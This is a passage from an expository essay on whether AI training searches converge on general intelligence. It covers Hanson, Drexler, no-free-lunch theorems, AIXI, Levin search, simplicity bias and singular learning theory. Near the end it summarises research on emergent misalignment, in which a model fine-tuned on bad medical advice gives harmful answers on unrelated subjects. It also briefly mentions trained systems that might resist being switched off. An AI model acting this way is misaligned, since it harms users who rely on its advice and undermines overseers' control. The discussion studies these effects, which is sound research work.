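Coordination is the harder problem. Opening a factory involves finance, engineering, law and hiring, and somebody has to divide up the work and revise the plan when a supplier goes bankrupt. A service that could do this for any project would be close to a general planner. Drexler answers that planning can also be a bounded service, which proposes plans for people to choose between. This could work, but it keeps people in charge only while they are willing to take the time to decide, and companies that let the planner act without approval will be faster.

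The industry has also moved partly away from Drexler's picture. Since 2019, developers have increasingly trained one large model on varied data and then adapted it to many jobs. Customers may still buy bounded services, but the same general model often underlies dozens of them. This fits Drexler's view of the products better than his view of the systems behind them.

### Hanson's accumulated detail

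Hanson, an economist, debated the future of AI with Yudkowsky in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He argued that minds are powerful mainly because they contain many facts, skills and methods, each useful in a narrow range of situations, and that their overall architecture matters less. Economies grow in much the same way. A modern car factory is better than one from 1920 because of thousands of improvements in areas such as paint, bearings and scheduling, and no single insight accounts for most of the difference.

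Hanson's *The Betterness Explosion* (2011) parodies the idea of an intelligence explosion. People call some things better than others, so one could imagine a general quantity called betterness, and a machine that increases its own betterness, which makes it better at increasing its betterness, until it overtakes the world. Nobody finds this frightening, because "better" summarises many separate qualities and there is no single thing to increase. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" does too.

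Many small improvements can add up to a large one. If each of 10,000 tricks makes a worker 0.05% more productive, together they multiply output by about 148, yet the loss of any one would be too small to notice. On Hanson's view, no single secret explains the total, though an observer who saw only the total might look for one, and a newcomer who wants to catch up has to acquire most of the tricks.

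The best reply is that a simple learning algorithm, such as the one Byrnes expects to find in the cortex, could acquire them. Language models provide some evidence for both sides. Their training procedure is short enough to describe in a paragraph, but the trained model consists of many billions of numbers and depends on text in which people had already written down a vast amount of detail.

The remaining disagreement is about speed. A person who grew up alone on an island would have a normal human brain but would not invent the steam engine, which suggests that much of what looks like human intelligence accumulated over many generations. A good learner could collect the useful detail quickly if most of it is already in print or can be worked out from what is, but even a superb learner would have to wait for detail that comes only from slow trial and error. Hanson's argument is strongest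 in fields where the knowledge is unwritten and experiments take years, and much weaker in mathematics.

### Whether there is anything general to converge on

Some critics think the question is badly posed. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports his argument that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

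According to a summary by the brokerage platform Webull, Hassabis argued that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Every real system has to specialise to some extent. But a human brain can in theory learn any computable task given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks the same is true of today's large AI models. Human beings evolved to hunt and gather, but went on to invent chess and modern engineering.

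Counting supports LeCun up to a point. Sixty yes-or-no signals can form 2⁶⁰ patterns, or about 10¹⁸, and writing down a function that answers yes or no to each pattern takes one bit per pattern if the answers follow no rule. Suppose that 10¹⁵ bits are enough to record every connection in a human brain. However those connections were set, brains of that size could then compute only a vanishing fraction of the functions on sixty signals. But nearly all the functions they miss are arbitrary lists of answers, which nobody could learn from examples or would want to. Hassabis can give up all of those and lose nothing. (The same reply applies to the no-free-lunch theorems, by which no learner beats any other on average over all possible problems.)

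The point about what a brain could learn in theory helps him less, because the Game of Life can also carry out any computation in theory. Chess and engineering are better evidence, because people with ordinary brains learned them within a lifetime, though hunter-gatherer life selected for neither.

LeCun has since co-authored a proposal for a different goal. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* reports that he and his co-authors argue that evolution specialised human intelligence and that people can't see their own blind spots. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that LeCun also said in 2026 that real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, and that today's language models lack it. That ability is very close to what this debate means by a general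 strategy, so LeCun and Hassabis seem to disagree less about whether it exists than about what to call it and which machines have it.

A related objection is that intelligence has no single scale. François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that a mind is always fitted to a body, an environment and a culture, and that talking about its intelligence apart from them makes little sense. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills within a stated range of tasks, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject the idea of a ladder of intelligence with insects near the bottom and superintelligence at the top. They prefer to focus on a system's power to change its environment. People have gained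 a great deal of that power through tools and institutions, with much the same brains as before.

Wolfram's tournaments illustrate the problem, though he doesn't apply them to intelligence. In matching pennies, one three-state machine has the highest mean score and another has the highest median. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, the best two-state machine cooperates until its opponent betrays it, then never cooperates again. It takes the lead only after 13 rounds. Tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move and famously won an earlier tournament among programs that people had submitted, finishes well down the list. Even with rules this simple, which player is best depends on the game, the opponents, the number of rounds and the kind of average.

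Still, the lack of a single scale doesn't rule out superintelligence. The ten-state machine scored the maximum against every two-state opponent, so no weighting of those opponents could rank a rival above it. A superintelligence would be in much the same position relative to people. The objection is stronger against forecasts that extend one rising line past the village idiot and Einstein, because a system can rise along that line while remaining poor at something essential.

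### What these critics should expect

The four lines of argument support different predictions, and some of them could fail without harming the others:

- Networks that start from different random weights and learn the same task will give the same answers by different means, and will make different mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers who look inside will find a few mechanisms they can explain and a large remainder they can't. This follows most directly from Wolfram's experiments.
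- More varied training will mostly add specialised parts. Performance will decline as new cases become less like the old ones, as it did when the ten-state machine met three-state opponents.
- Gains will come from many small improvements by many developers, and each new field will need its own data and practice. Hanson would not expect one discovery to put a single project far ahead of everyone else.
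- Collections of bounded services will match general agents at most valuable work, at a price customers accept. Drexler's view would be in trouble if companies that gave one agent a free hand kept beating those that didn't.
- The ranking of AI systems will keep changing with the choice of test, and superhuman skills will sit beside elementary failures. A series of systems that each beat the previous one on every kind of test would count against this.
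- Unintended goals will turn up in trained systems, but they will lead to many different kinds of behaviour, with no shared tendency to gather resources or resist being switched off. Of these critics, Wolfram comes closest to saying so.

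## Whether a compact general algorithm exists

A search can end at a general strategy only if the space of algorithms contains one. Soares and Yudkowsky expect a simple structure behind all effective thinking, while Hanson expects mostly accumulated detail. Mathematics limits what a short algorithm can do, but it can't settle their disagreement. With unlimited time, a short program can learn practically any pattern the physical world could produce. The difficulty is finding a program that is short and general but also fast enough to use.

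### No free lunch

The best-known argument against a general algorithm is in Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They considered problems that assign a score to each of a finite number of candidates, and algorithms that search for a good score by testing candidates one at a time, without repeats. They proved that any two such algorithms have the same average performance over all possible problems. By this measure, a method that always moves uphill is no better at finding a peak than one that always moves downhill.

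Boolean functions of two inputs show why. Such a function takes two bits and returns 0 or 1. There are four possible inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11), so there are 2⁴ = 16 of these functions. Suppose a search has to find an input for which the function returns 1. Its first try succeeds on 8 of the 16 functions, its second on 4 more, its third on 2 more and its fourth on 1 more, whatever order it tries the inputs in. The remaining function returns 0 for every input.

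Learning from examples works out the same way. Suppose a learner has seen the answers to 00, 01 and 10 and has to guess the answer to 11. Two functions always fit what it has seen, and they disagree about 11:

| Answers to 00, 01, 10 | Function that answers 0 to 11 | Function that answers 1 to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | both inputs are 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | only the first input is 1 | the first input is 1 |
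| 0, 1, 0 | only the second input is 1 | the second input is 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | exactly one input is 1 | at least one input is 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | neither input is 1 | the inputs are equal |
| 1, 0, 1 | the second input is 0 | the first is 1 or the second is 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | the first input is 0 | the second is 1 or the first is 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | the inputs are not both 1 | always 1 |

Whatever the learner guesses in each row, it is right about one function and wrong about the other, so even a careful learner scores 8 out of 16, no better than a coin flip. Wolpert proved the general version in 1996, showing that every learner averages 50% on examples it hasn't seen, over all yes-or-no classification problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) recount this result in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*.

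These theorems rule out an algorithm that beats the others on average across all possible problems, but the attractor argument requires only one that does well on the problems the world contains. The theorems give every function equal weight, which is one choice of measure among many, and under that choice almost all the functions being averaged are close to random. For example, a yes-or-no function of 20 bits has 1,048,576 answers, and fewer than 1 in 500,000 such functions have a description even 20 bits shorter than the full list of answers.

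Wolpert and Macready agree that real problems don't follow a flat distribution, but they reply that structure justifies an algorithm only if somebody knows the structure and chooses the algorithm to match. They got the same result when they averaged over all possible distributions of problems. Believers in a general algorithm therefore have to say what kind of structure the world has, not just that it has some.

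Goldblum and colleagues answer that real data have low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. They used trained networks to compress the correct labels of many datasets, and the compressed labels were usually much shorter than a plain list. They also arranged each row of tabular data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, as a small picture, and trained a network designed for photographs to classify the pictures. The network did well even though the pictures had none of the structure of a photograph, and its bias toward simple functions explained most of its success. Language models had a similar bias. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and even untrained models with random weights were biased toward simple patterns.

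This is good evidence that one learning algorithm can work across many subjects. It probably makes the world look more orderly than it is, because people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern.

### An ideal that no computer can run

If simplicity is the structure that real problems share, there may be a best way to exploit it. Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1964, now called Solomonoff induction. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, weights each by 2 to the minus its length in bits, and predicts by a weighted vote. If a 10-bit program and a 20-bit program both fit the data, the shorter one counts 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much. If the shorter one later makes a wrong prediction, it loses its vote and the longer one determines the next prediction.

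The computer scientist Marcus Hutter explains how fast this works in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). The method's error at each step can be measured as (1 − p)², where p is the probability it gave to the bit that came next. If a program of K bits produces the sequence, these errors add up to at most about 0.35 × K over the whole infinite sequence, or about 347 for K = 1,000. Each time the method gives the correct bit a probability below one half, the error is more than 0.25, so for K = 1,000 this can happen at most 1,386 times.

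Hutter extended the idea from predicting to acting. His ideal agent, AIXI, treats the world as an unknown program that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. It scores each possible plan by adding up

2^(−length of q) × (total reward the plan would earn if q were the world)

over every program q that fits its experience so far. Then it takes the first action of the plan with the highest score. Suppose that only two programs fit. In a 10-bit program, the left lever pays 1 and the right lever nothing. In a 12-bit program, the right lever pays 10 and the left nothing. The shorter program has four times the weight, so for a single pull left scores 4 and right scores 10, and AIXI pulls the right lever. If nothing comes out, the 12-bit program no longer fits, and AIXI switches to the left.

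Hutter thinks there are strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, though he expects this to hold and doesn't present it as a theorem. He also notes that guarantees like the one for prediction can't hold for any agent that acts, because one bad action may eliminate all later opportunities.

Solomonoff induction and AIXI have very short definitions, but neither is an algorithm. To run either exactly, a computer would have to determine which of infinitely many programs will eventually produce the right output and which will run forever without doing so, and no program can do that in general. A computer could approximate AIXI's choice better and better, but it could never confirm that it had found that choice. A search through the space of algorithms therefore cannot end at either one. At most, they show a direction in which algorithms could improve.

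### The price of a computable version

In 1973, Leonid Levin found a related method that does run on a computer. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. Levin search runs all programs side by side, gives each program of l bits a 2⁻ˡ share of the time, and checks their outputs. If the fastest program is l bits long and needs time t to find and check the solution, Levin search takes at most about 2ˡ × t (Chedid, 2017, *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*).

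The factor 2ˡ stays the same however large the problem grows, so Levin search is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor. In practice, that factor makes the method impractical. If the best program takes one second and is 20 bits long, Levin search could need 12 days. If the program is 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, it could need 4 × 10²² years. In *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms*, Hutter writes that the factor "somewhat limits the applicability" of the method.

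Hutter found a way to reduce the factor to 5 and cover any precisely defined problem. The method in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* searches through mathematical proofs for programs that provably solve the problem within a known time. But by the formula Chedid quotes, finding a 1,000-bit proof would take more than 10³⁰² steps.

AIXI has a computable version, AIXItl, which limits the programs it considers to length l and running time t. Before it starts, it looks for programs that provably never overestimate their expected reward. At each step it runs all of these and follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that, by a measure based on those estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any such program within the limits. Its code is very short, and doubling l adds only about one bit to it. But each decision takes time of the order of 2ˡ × t,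 and Hutter calls the factor 2ˡ "unreasonably large".

So compact general algorithms exist in a strict sense, but only the outer procedure is compact. The program it selects performs the task, and that program may be long and may be just a large collection of special-purpose rules. Someone could accept all these theorems and still agree with Hanson about every system anyone will ever build. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, regards agents such as AIXItl as physically infeasible. He expects general intelligence with limited resources to depend on several kinds of learning that help one another when they get stuck.

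### Simple predictors fail on simple sequences

In 2006, Shane Legg proved a theorem that seems to count directly against a compact general algorithm. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* considers predictors that a computer can run, with unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Legg showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n, give or take a fixed constant.

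For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor expects from the bits before it. The predictor therefore gets every bit wrong. The program that writes the sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence about as simple as itself. If a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence constructed to defeat it must have complexity above n, so the predictor's own complexity can't be much below n.

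For example, suppose a predictor first predicts 0 and then always expects the last bit to repeat. Its contrarian sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, one of the simplest sequences. A better predictor would notice the alternation, but it would have a contrarian sequence of its own. The same construction prevents any fixed player from winning every game of matching pennies. It also gives another reason why no computer can run Solomonoff induction, which learns every sequence that a program can produce. If a program could run it, another program could produce its contrarian sequence, which the induction would fail to learn.

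Above a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, no one can prove mathematically that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity, even though such predictors exist. Legg therefore expected people to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. If he is right, a trial-and-error search such as gradient descent may find algorithms that nobody could derive from first principles.

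### Whether a short rule can learn the rest

Legg's theorem does not rule out a powerful predictor whose core is a short learning rule, provided the rule first picks up enough complexity from data other than the sequence it has to predict. Training on the sequence itself does not help, because Legg already allows the predictor to see any amount of it. But a 10,000-bit rule that has memorised a million bits of other, patternless data is a predictor with a complexity of about a million bits, so the theorem no longer prevents it from being powerful.

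But the data must contain the right information. Legg describes a predictor that learns everything up to complexity n and consists of a short program plus one number of about n bits. This number is the count of programs up to that length that produce output forever. No program can calculate the count for every n. If one could, the whole predictor would be short, contradicting the theorem. Ordinary training data are very unlikely to contain this number.

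A stronger reply is that the sequences that no simple predictor can learn take an enormous time to compute, as Legg proved. One short predictor learns every sequence for which some program eventually takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth bit. For the 300th bit, that allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practically anything that a physical process could generate falls within this limit, so Legg's theorem doesn't rule out a simple core that works in the actual world.

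Legg's short predictor again needs an impractical amount of computation. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, so a single prediction takes about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps when n = 100. The contrarian trick also works against fast predictors, because running a predictor and reversing its answer takes hardly longer than running it. Every fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is both simple and quick to produce. Encryption similarly relies on a short key and a fast program producing a stream of bits that no known method can predict in a reasonable time.

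Only evidence can settle how much of nature is like an encrypted message, and Goldblum and colleagues report results suggesting that a good deal of it isn't. They also note that 280 characters of code can specify an image classifier close to the best of its time, although the code calls on a large library of ready-made functions. But short rules have also failed to capture patterns that have short descriptions. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input, and on some simple recursive problems they learn shortcuts that fail on new cases. Letting a model reason in writing before it answers loosens the limit on computation but doesn't remove it.

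### What every general agent has to know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what a general agent must contain, rather than how short it can be. Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in. Its goals have several stages, such as reaching one state and then another, and some goals offer a choice between two such series. For every goal of up to n stages, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate.

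They proved that the choices of any such agent reveal how its environment works. If an action leads to a particular state with probability P, an outsider who knows only how the agent responds to goals can estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = ½ and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals of 101 stages and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 stages.

The method gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways. Suppose the agent has to press an unreliable switch 100 times and must commit at the start to getting either at most 30 successes or more than 30. Its choice shows which result is more likely. Repeating the test with other thresholds shows where the agent's choice changes, which gives an estimate of how often the switch works. An agent that knew nothing about the switch would choose badly and fail too many of its goals.

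Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that the theorem doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate results, because even a perfect agent of that kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

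The theorem implies that two general agents in the same environment must contain much the same information about it, whatever search produced them. Because the proof uses only n fairly simple goals, training on a modest set of tasks could in principle give an agent the knowledge it needs for any task in that environment. This supports the first step of Soares's argument, that agents trained differently learn the same lessons.

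But Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem proves only that the agent's choices contain a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the best action for every goal and every history would also satisfy the theorem. An agent could also have the information without being able to use it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine perfect play, but nobody has worked out perfect play from them.

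The result also counts against the hope that a finished general agent will be compact. The agent can ignore rare events, but otherwise its model has to be as detailed as the environment requires. Training such an agent is therefore at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. Hanson could cite this as support for his view, since most of what the agent has to know is detail.

### The size of the genome

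None of these theorems shows that a learner can be short, general and fast at once. The human brain is the best evidence that one can. It learns a very wide range of skills in real time and grows from instructions in the genome. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the genome has room for little more than a learning procedure and a rough initial layout, so the brain must learn nearly everything else.

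The numbers make the first half of this argument convincing. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying the neuron at the far end of a connection takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits. The list is about 600,000 times too long to fit, so the genome has to rely on repetition. For example, instructions for one small patch of the brain's main visual area, used repeatedly, could build most of the area, which contains some 200 million neurons.

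A rival theory, evolved modularity, holds that natural selection equipped the mind with many inborn programs for tasks such as recognising faces and finding food. The essay's main evidence against it comes from rewired brains. In 2000, researchers reported redirecting signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. That region developed the kind of feature detectors found in visual cortex and supported vision, though less well than visual cortex normally does. Some blind people who navigate by echoes process them largely in visual cortex. These cases are strong evidence that the senses share a learning procedure, but weaker evidence that the same procedure accounts for planning and language.

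The genome limits the complexity of the brain's inborn learning algorithm, but at 750 megabytes the limit is loose. Even if only 1% of the genome described how the cortex learns, that would be 7.5 megabytes, about as much text as a dozen long novels. That is enough for an elaborate algorithm and many special-purpose rules. The essay itself acknowledges that practical learning machines are "too complex to reduce to a few lines of math". Byrnes's much simpler core would fit within the limit, but so would a complex algorithm.

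The cap also doesn't explain how a search could find such an algorithm. A 7.5-megabyte program is 60 million bits long, and finding it by trying programs in order of length could take 2^60,000,000 attempts. Natural selection made far fewer. Either small improvements led most of the way to the algorithm, or a far larger share of possible programs would work than this count implies.

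## How much of the space leads to general solutions

A search changes genes or weights, and a fixed process, such as growth in an animal or calculation in a network, turns them into behaviour. Many genomes can build the same body, and many settings of the weights compute the same function, so some outcomes take up far more of the space than others. Researchers have measured these shares in several systems, and the largest usually belong to simple outcomes. This simplicity bias could make a general strategy much easier to find than its extreme rarity in a count of individual programs suggests, provided that the strategy is also simple.

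### Why random choices give simple results

*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) explains the bias toward simplicity with monkeys at typewriters. Suppose a typewriter has 50 keys. A monkey hitting them at random has about 1 chance in 10¹⁶⁹⁹ of typing the thousand digits 010101…. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types, a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times is enough, and the chance of typing that is about 1 in 5 × 10³⁵. A thousand digits without a pattern have no such short program. Solomonoff's weighting of programs by length relies on the same effect, but it assumes a computer that can run any program, and cells and neural networks are more limited.

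Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a version for more ordinary systems. If someone picks an input at random, the probability of getting the output x is at most about

2^(−a × K(x) − b)

Here K(x) is an estimate of the output's complexity, usually based on how far a computer can compress it. The constants a and b depend on the system but not on the output. With a = 1 and b = 0, the probability is at most 1 in 1,024 for an output with a complexity of 10 bits, and at most about 1 in a billion for one of 30 bits.

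One of their tests used RNA, a chain that folds on itself and is built from four kinds of chemical unit. A chain of 55 units has about 10³³ possible sequences but only about 10¹³ folded structures, and fewer than 0.1% of the structures account for half the sequences. Dingle and colleagues estimated that a is 0.32 for this system, so every 10 extra units of complexity lower the ceiling about ninefold. They found the same pattern in models of a biological clock, a trading strategy and plant growth.

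The formula gives only an upper limit on how often an output appears, so a simple output can still be rare. A randomly chosen input will probably produce an output that appears about as often as its limit allows, but an output chosen at random from the full list of outputs will probably appear far less often than its limit allows.

The bound also requires many more inputs than outputs and a simple rule connecting them. Dingle and colleagues deliberately broke the second condition with a rule based on a 32 × 32 grid of random plus and minus ones. A tiny share of the outputs still came from more than half of the inputs, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones, because the random grid determined which outputs were common. Neural networks seem to meet the second condition. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018)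 points out that a short procedure covers a network of any size: read the list of weights, put them in place and run the network on every input. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, nobody has yet determined which other systems will show the bias.

### Measuring basins in neural networks

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, came close to measuring basins of attraction directly. They trained a network a million times, from different random weights, to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each run used 10,000 images and stopped as soon as the network labelled them all correctly. They then recorded the network's answers on 100 new images. There are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, and a network of that size can in principle produce any of them while still fitting the training images. They took the share of runs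 that produced a given set of answers as the size of its basin.

A few tens of answer sets accounted for 90% of the runs, and the trained networks averaged fewer than two mistakes. Among all 10³⁰ sets, more than half get between 47 and 53 of the images wrong, and only about 1 in 10²⁵ gets three or fewer wrong.

Mingard and colleagues estimated which answers a network would give if its weights were drawn at random, keeping only the draws that fitted all 10,000 training images. Doing this directly was infeasible, so they used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The same few tens of answer sets again took up 90% of the probability. In this task, the size of a basin therefore depended mainly on how many settings of the weights give its answers, and much less on how gradient descent searched. Networks of other designs, trained on pictures of clothing and on film reviews,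 behaved similarly.

These experiments compared only behaviour, on at most 100 images, and sorting odd digits from even ones is far from general intelligence. But the result refutes one simple argument against attractors, that separate searches will scatter among the possible outcomes because there are so many of them.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a bias toward simple functions makes them more likely as a group only if each function's probability more than halves with every extra bit of complexity. If it exactly halves, all complexities are about equally likely. If it falls more slowly, complex functions are more likely as a group because there are so many more of them. Suppose the probability falls as 2^(−0.8K). Then each function of complexity 10 is far more likely than each function of complexity 100, but the functions of complexity 100 are together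 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as likely as those of complexity 10.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested this with Boolean functions of seven inputs, which have 128 possible input combinations and number about 3 × 10³⁸. They trained networks on the right answers for 64 combinations and tested them on the other 64. They varied the strength of the simplicity bias by changing the spread of the random starting weights. With a narrow spread, the bias nearly cancelled the effect of there being far more complex functions than simple ones, and the network learned simple targets well. With a spread eight times as wide, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions outnumbered them by so much that the network mostly settled on functions more complex than the target. It made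 many more mistakes on simple targets as a result. Both networks did badly when the target was very complex.

The width of the basin therefore depends partly on design. Changing the spread of a network's initial weights can make a network that finds simple rules usually miss them, even though it can still represent exactly the same functions.

### Evolution without selection for simplicity

Natural selection works on genomes, so the same argument should apply to living things. Johnston and colleagues tested it with digital genomes that describe square tiles and which of their sides stick together. A genome scored highest if its tiles assembled into any shape of exactly 16 squares. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn. Those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over their populations, about 230,000 times their share of all possible 16-square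 shapes.

Selection can't explain this, since all the shapes were equally fit. A symmetrical shape repeats the same few connections, so it needs fewer instructions. The rest of the genome is free to vary, which means many more genomes produce the shape and mutation reaches it sooner.

Real molecules show a similar pattern. RNA chains of 30 units can fold into about 3 million structures, but Johnston and colleagues found only 17,603 of them in a database of natural RNA. How often a structure appeared when they folded random sequences predicted fairly well how often it appeared in the database, with a correlation of 0.71. They also varied the 156 biochemical constants in a model of yeast cell division, and the normal cell's behaviour was both the simplest and the most common they found.

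Johnston and colleagues' theory concerns the first appearance of something new. They say it may not hold for complex traits influenced by many genes, where mutation may supply variation more evenly in all directions. Human intelligence is such a trait. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports simplicity bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer draws from a handful of numbers, but notes that clear evidence from the development of real bodies will be harder to get. The biological results therefore support simplicity bias much more strongly for molecules than for brains.

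### Wide valleys and the amount of data

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the width of a valley and the amount of data together determine where a learner ends up. If a network has a single weight w and its error is w², the error stays below 0.0001 as long as w is between −0.01 and 0.01. If the error is w⁴ instead, the range is −0.1 to 0.1, which is ten times as wide. Both valleys reach zero error at the bottom, but a random draw is ten times as likely to land near the bottom of the flatter one.

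The theory expresses this with a number λ. The share of weight settings whose error is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so λ is ½ for the first valley and ¼ for the second. A weight that doesn't affect the output adds nothing to λ. A low λ therefore belongs to a degenerate region, where the weights can vary in many ways without affecting the error. In this sense λ measures effective complexity, or how precisely the weights must be set for the solution to work.

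A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one setting of the weights. It spreads its belief over all of them, in proportion to how plausible each was beforehand and how well it predicted the data. After n examples, the belief in a whole region is proportional to e^(−F), where F is called the free energy and is about

nL + λ ln n

L is the region's excess loss, or how much its average error per example exceeds the best possible. The second term, λ ln n, comes from the width of the valley. Differences in error smaller than about 1/n are hardly detectable with n examples, so the region is weighted by the share of settings whose error is within 1/n of its minimum. That share is about n^(−λ), or e^(−λ ln n). The learner favours the region with the lower free energy.

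Suppose, for illustration, that a general solution has L = 0 and λ = 500, and a collection of special-purpose rules has L = 0.01 and λ = 100.

| Examples (n) | Free energy of the general solution | Free energy of the rules | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,454 | 701 | rules |
| 100,000 | 5,756 | 2,151 | rules |
| 527,000 | 6,587 | 6,587 | neither |
| 1,000,000 | 6,908 | 11,382 | general solution |

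The rules are more likely at first because their valley is much wider. But their small errors add up in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the penalty for precision grows only with log n. The two effects balance at about 527,000 examples. The odds change abruptly around that point, from about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the rules at 526,000 examples to about 10,000 to 1 against them at 528,000.

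The result depends heavily on L, the excess loss of the rules. If L were 0.001, the crossing would come at about 6.3 million examples. If the rules made no avoidable errors on the training tasks, L would be zero, and more examples of the same kind would never favor the general solution. Developers would have to add tasks on which the rules fail, or so many tasks that the rules themselves became complex. This agrees with Hubinger and colleagues' emphasis on variety.

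The formula describes Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. A Bayesian learner weighs the whole space at once, but gradient descent follows a single path and may stay among the rules long after the general solution becomes the better choice. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that the two would be closely related if the random noise in gradient descent had the same strength everywhere and in every direction, which it generally doesn't in real networks. The million runs on handwritten digits suggest that Bayesian learning can still approximate gradient descent well on small tasks, but they don't show that it does for a large language model.

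### Equal scores, different strategies

In 2019, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the last layer. They all got between 83.6% and 84.8% of ordinary test questions right. But on some less familiar questions, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, some copies were always wrong and the best was right 66% of the time. A copy that is always wrong may simply be checking whether the two sentences contain the same words.

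Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that such strategies can occupy separate regions of low error. They mixed the weights of pairs of trained models in different proportions. Within some groups of models, the error stayed low for every mixture, but it rose sharply when they mixed models from different groups. One group behaved as if word order didn't matter, and another relied on rules of thumb about sentence structure.

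Both studies used models that are now old and small, and neither shows how often today's models split up this way. The effect also occurs outside language. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues trained networks from 1,000 different starting points on the same half of a Boolean function. The networks all fitted that half perfectly but ended at many different functions, so a developer can't tell from the training score alone which basin a network is in.

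A language model trained further on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, may start giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues asked why the model doesn't learn to give bad advice only about medicine. They found that it can, but they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. They compared this narrow solution with the general one, in which the model gives harmful answers on many subjects. The general solution was more efficient, since it fitted the training answers better for a weight change of the same size. It was also more stable, because random changes to the weights did less damage to it.

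This is what we would expect if the general solution had a wider basin. A plausible reason is that a pretrained model already encodes harmful behaviour in some form, and strengthening it everywhere is easier than strengthening it only when the subject is medicine. If so, the size of the basin depends on what the model had already learned. "General" here describes a disposition to misbehave on many subjects. The model could already answer the questions, so the result is only indirect evidence about where general ability comes from.

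The effect may also be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it very sensitive to small details of the training data. Adding a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but most of that improvement disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths of the responses. They also found little evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment, which makes it risky to infer a broad basin from a few training datasets.

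### What to count

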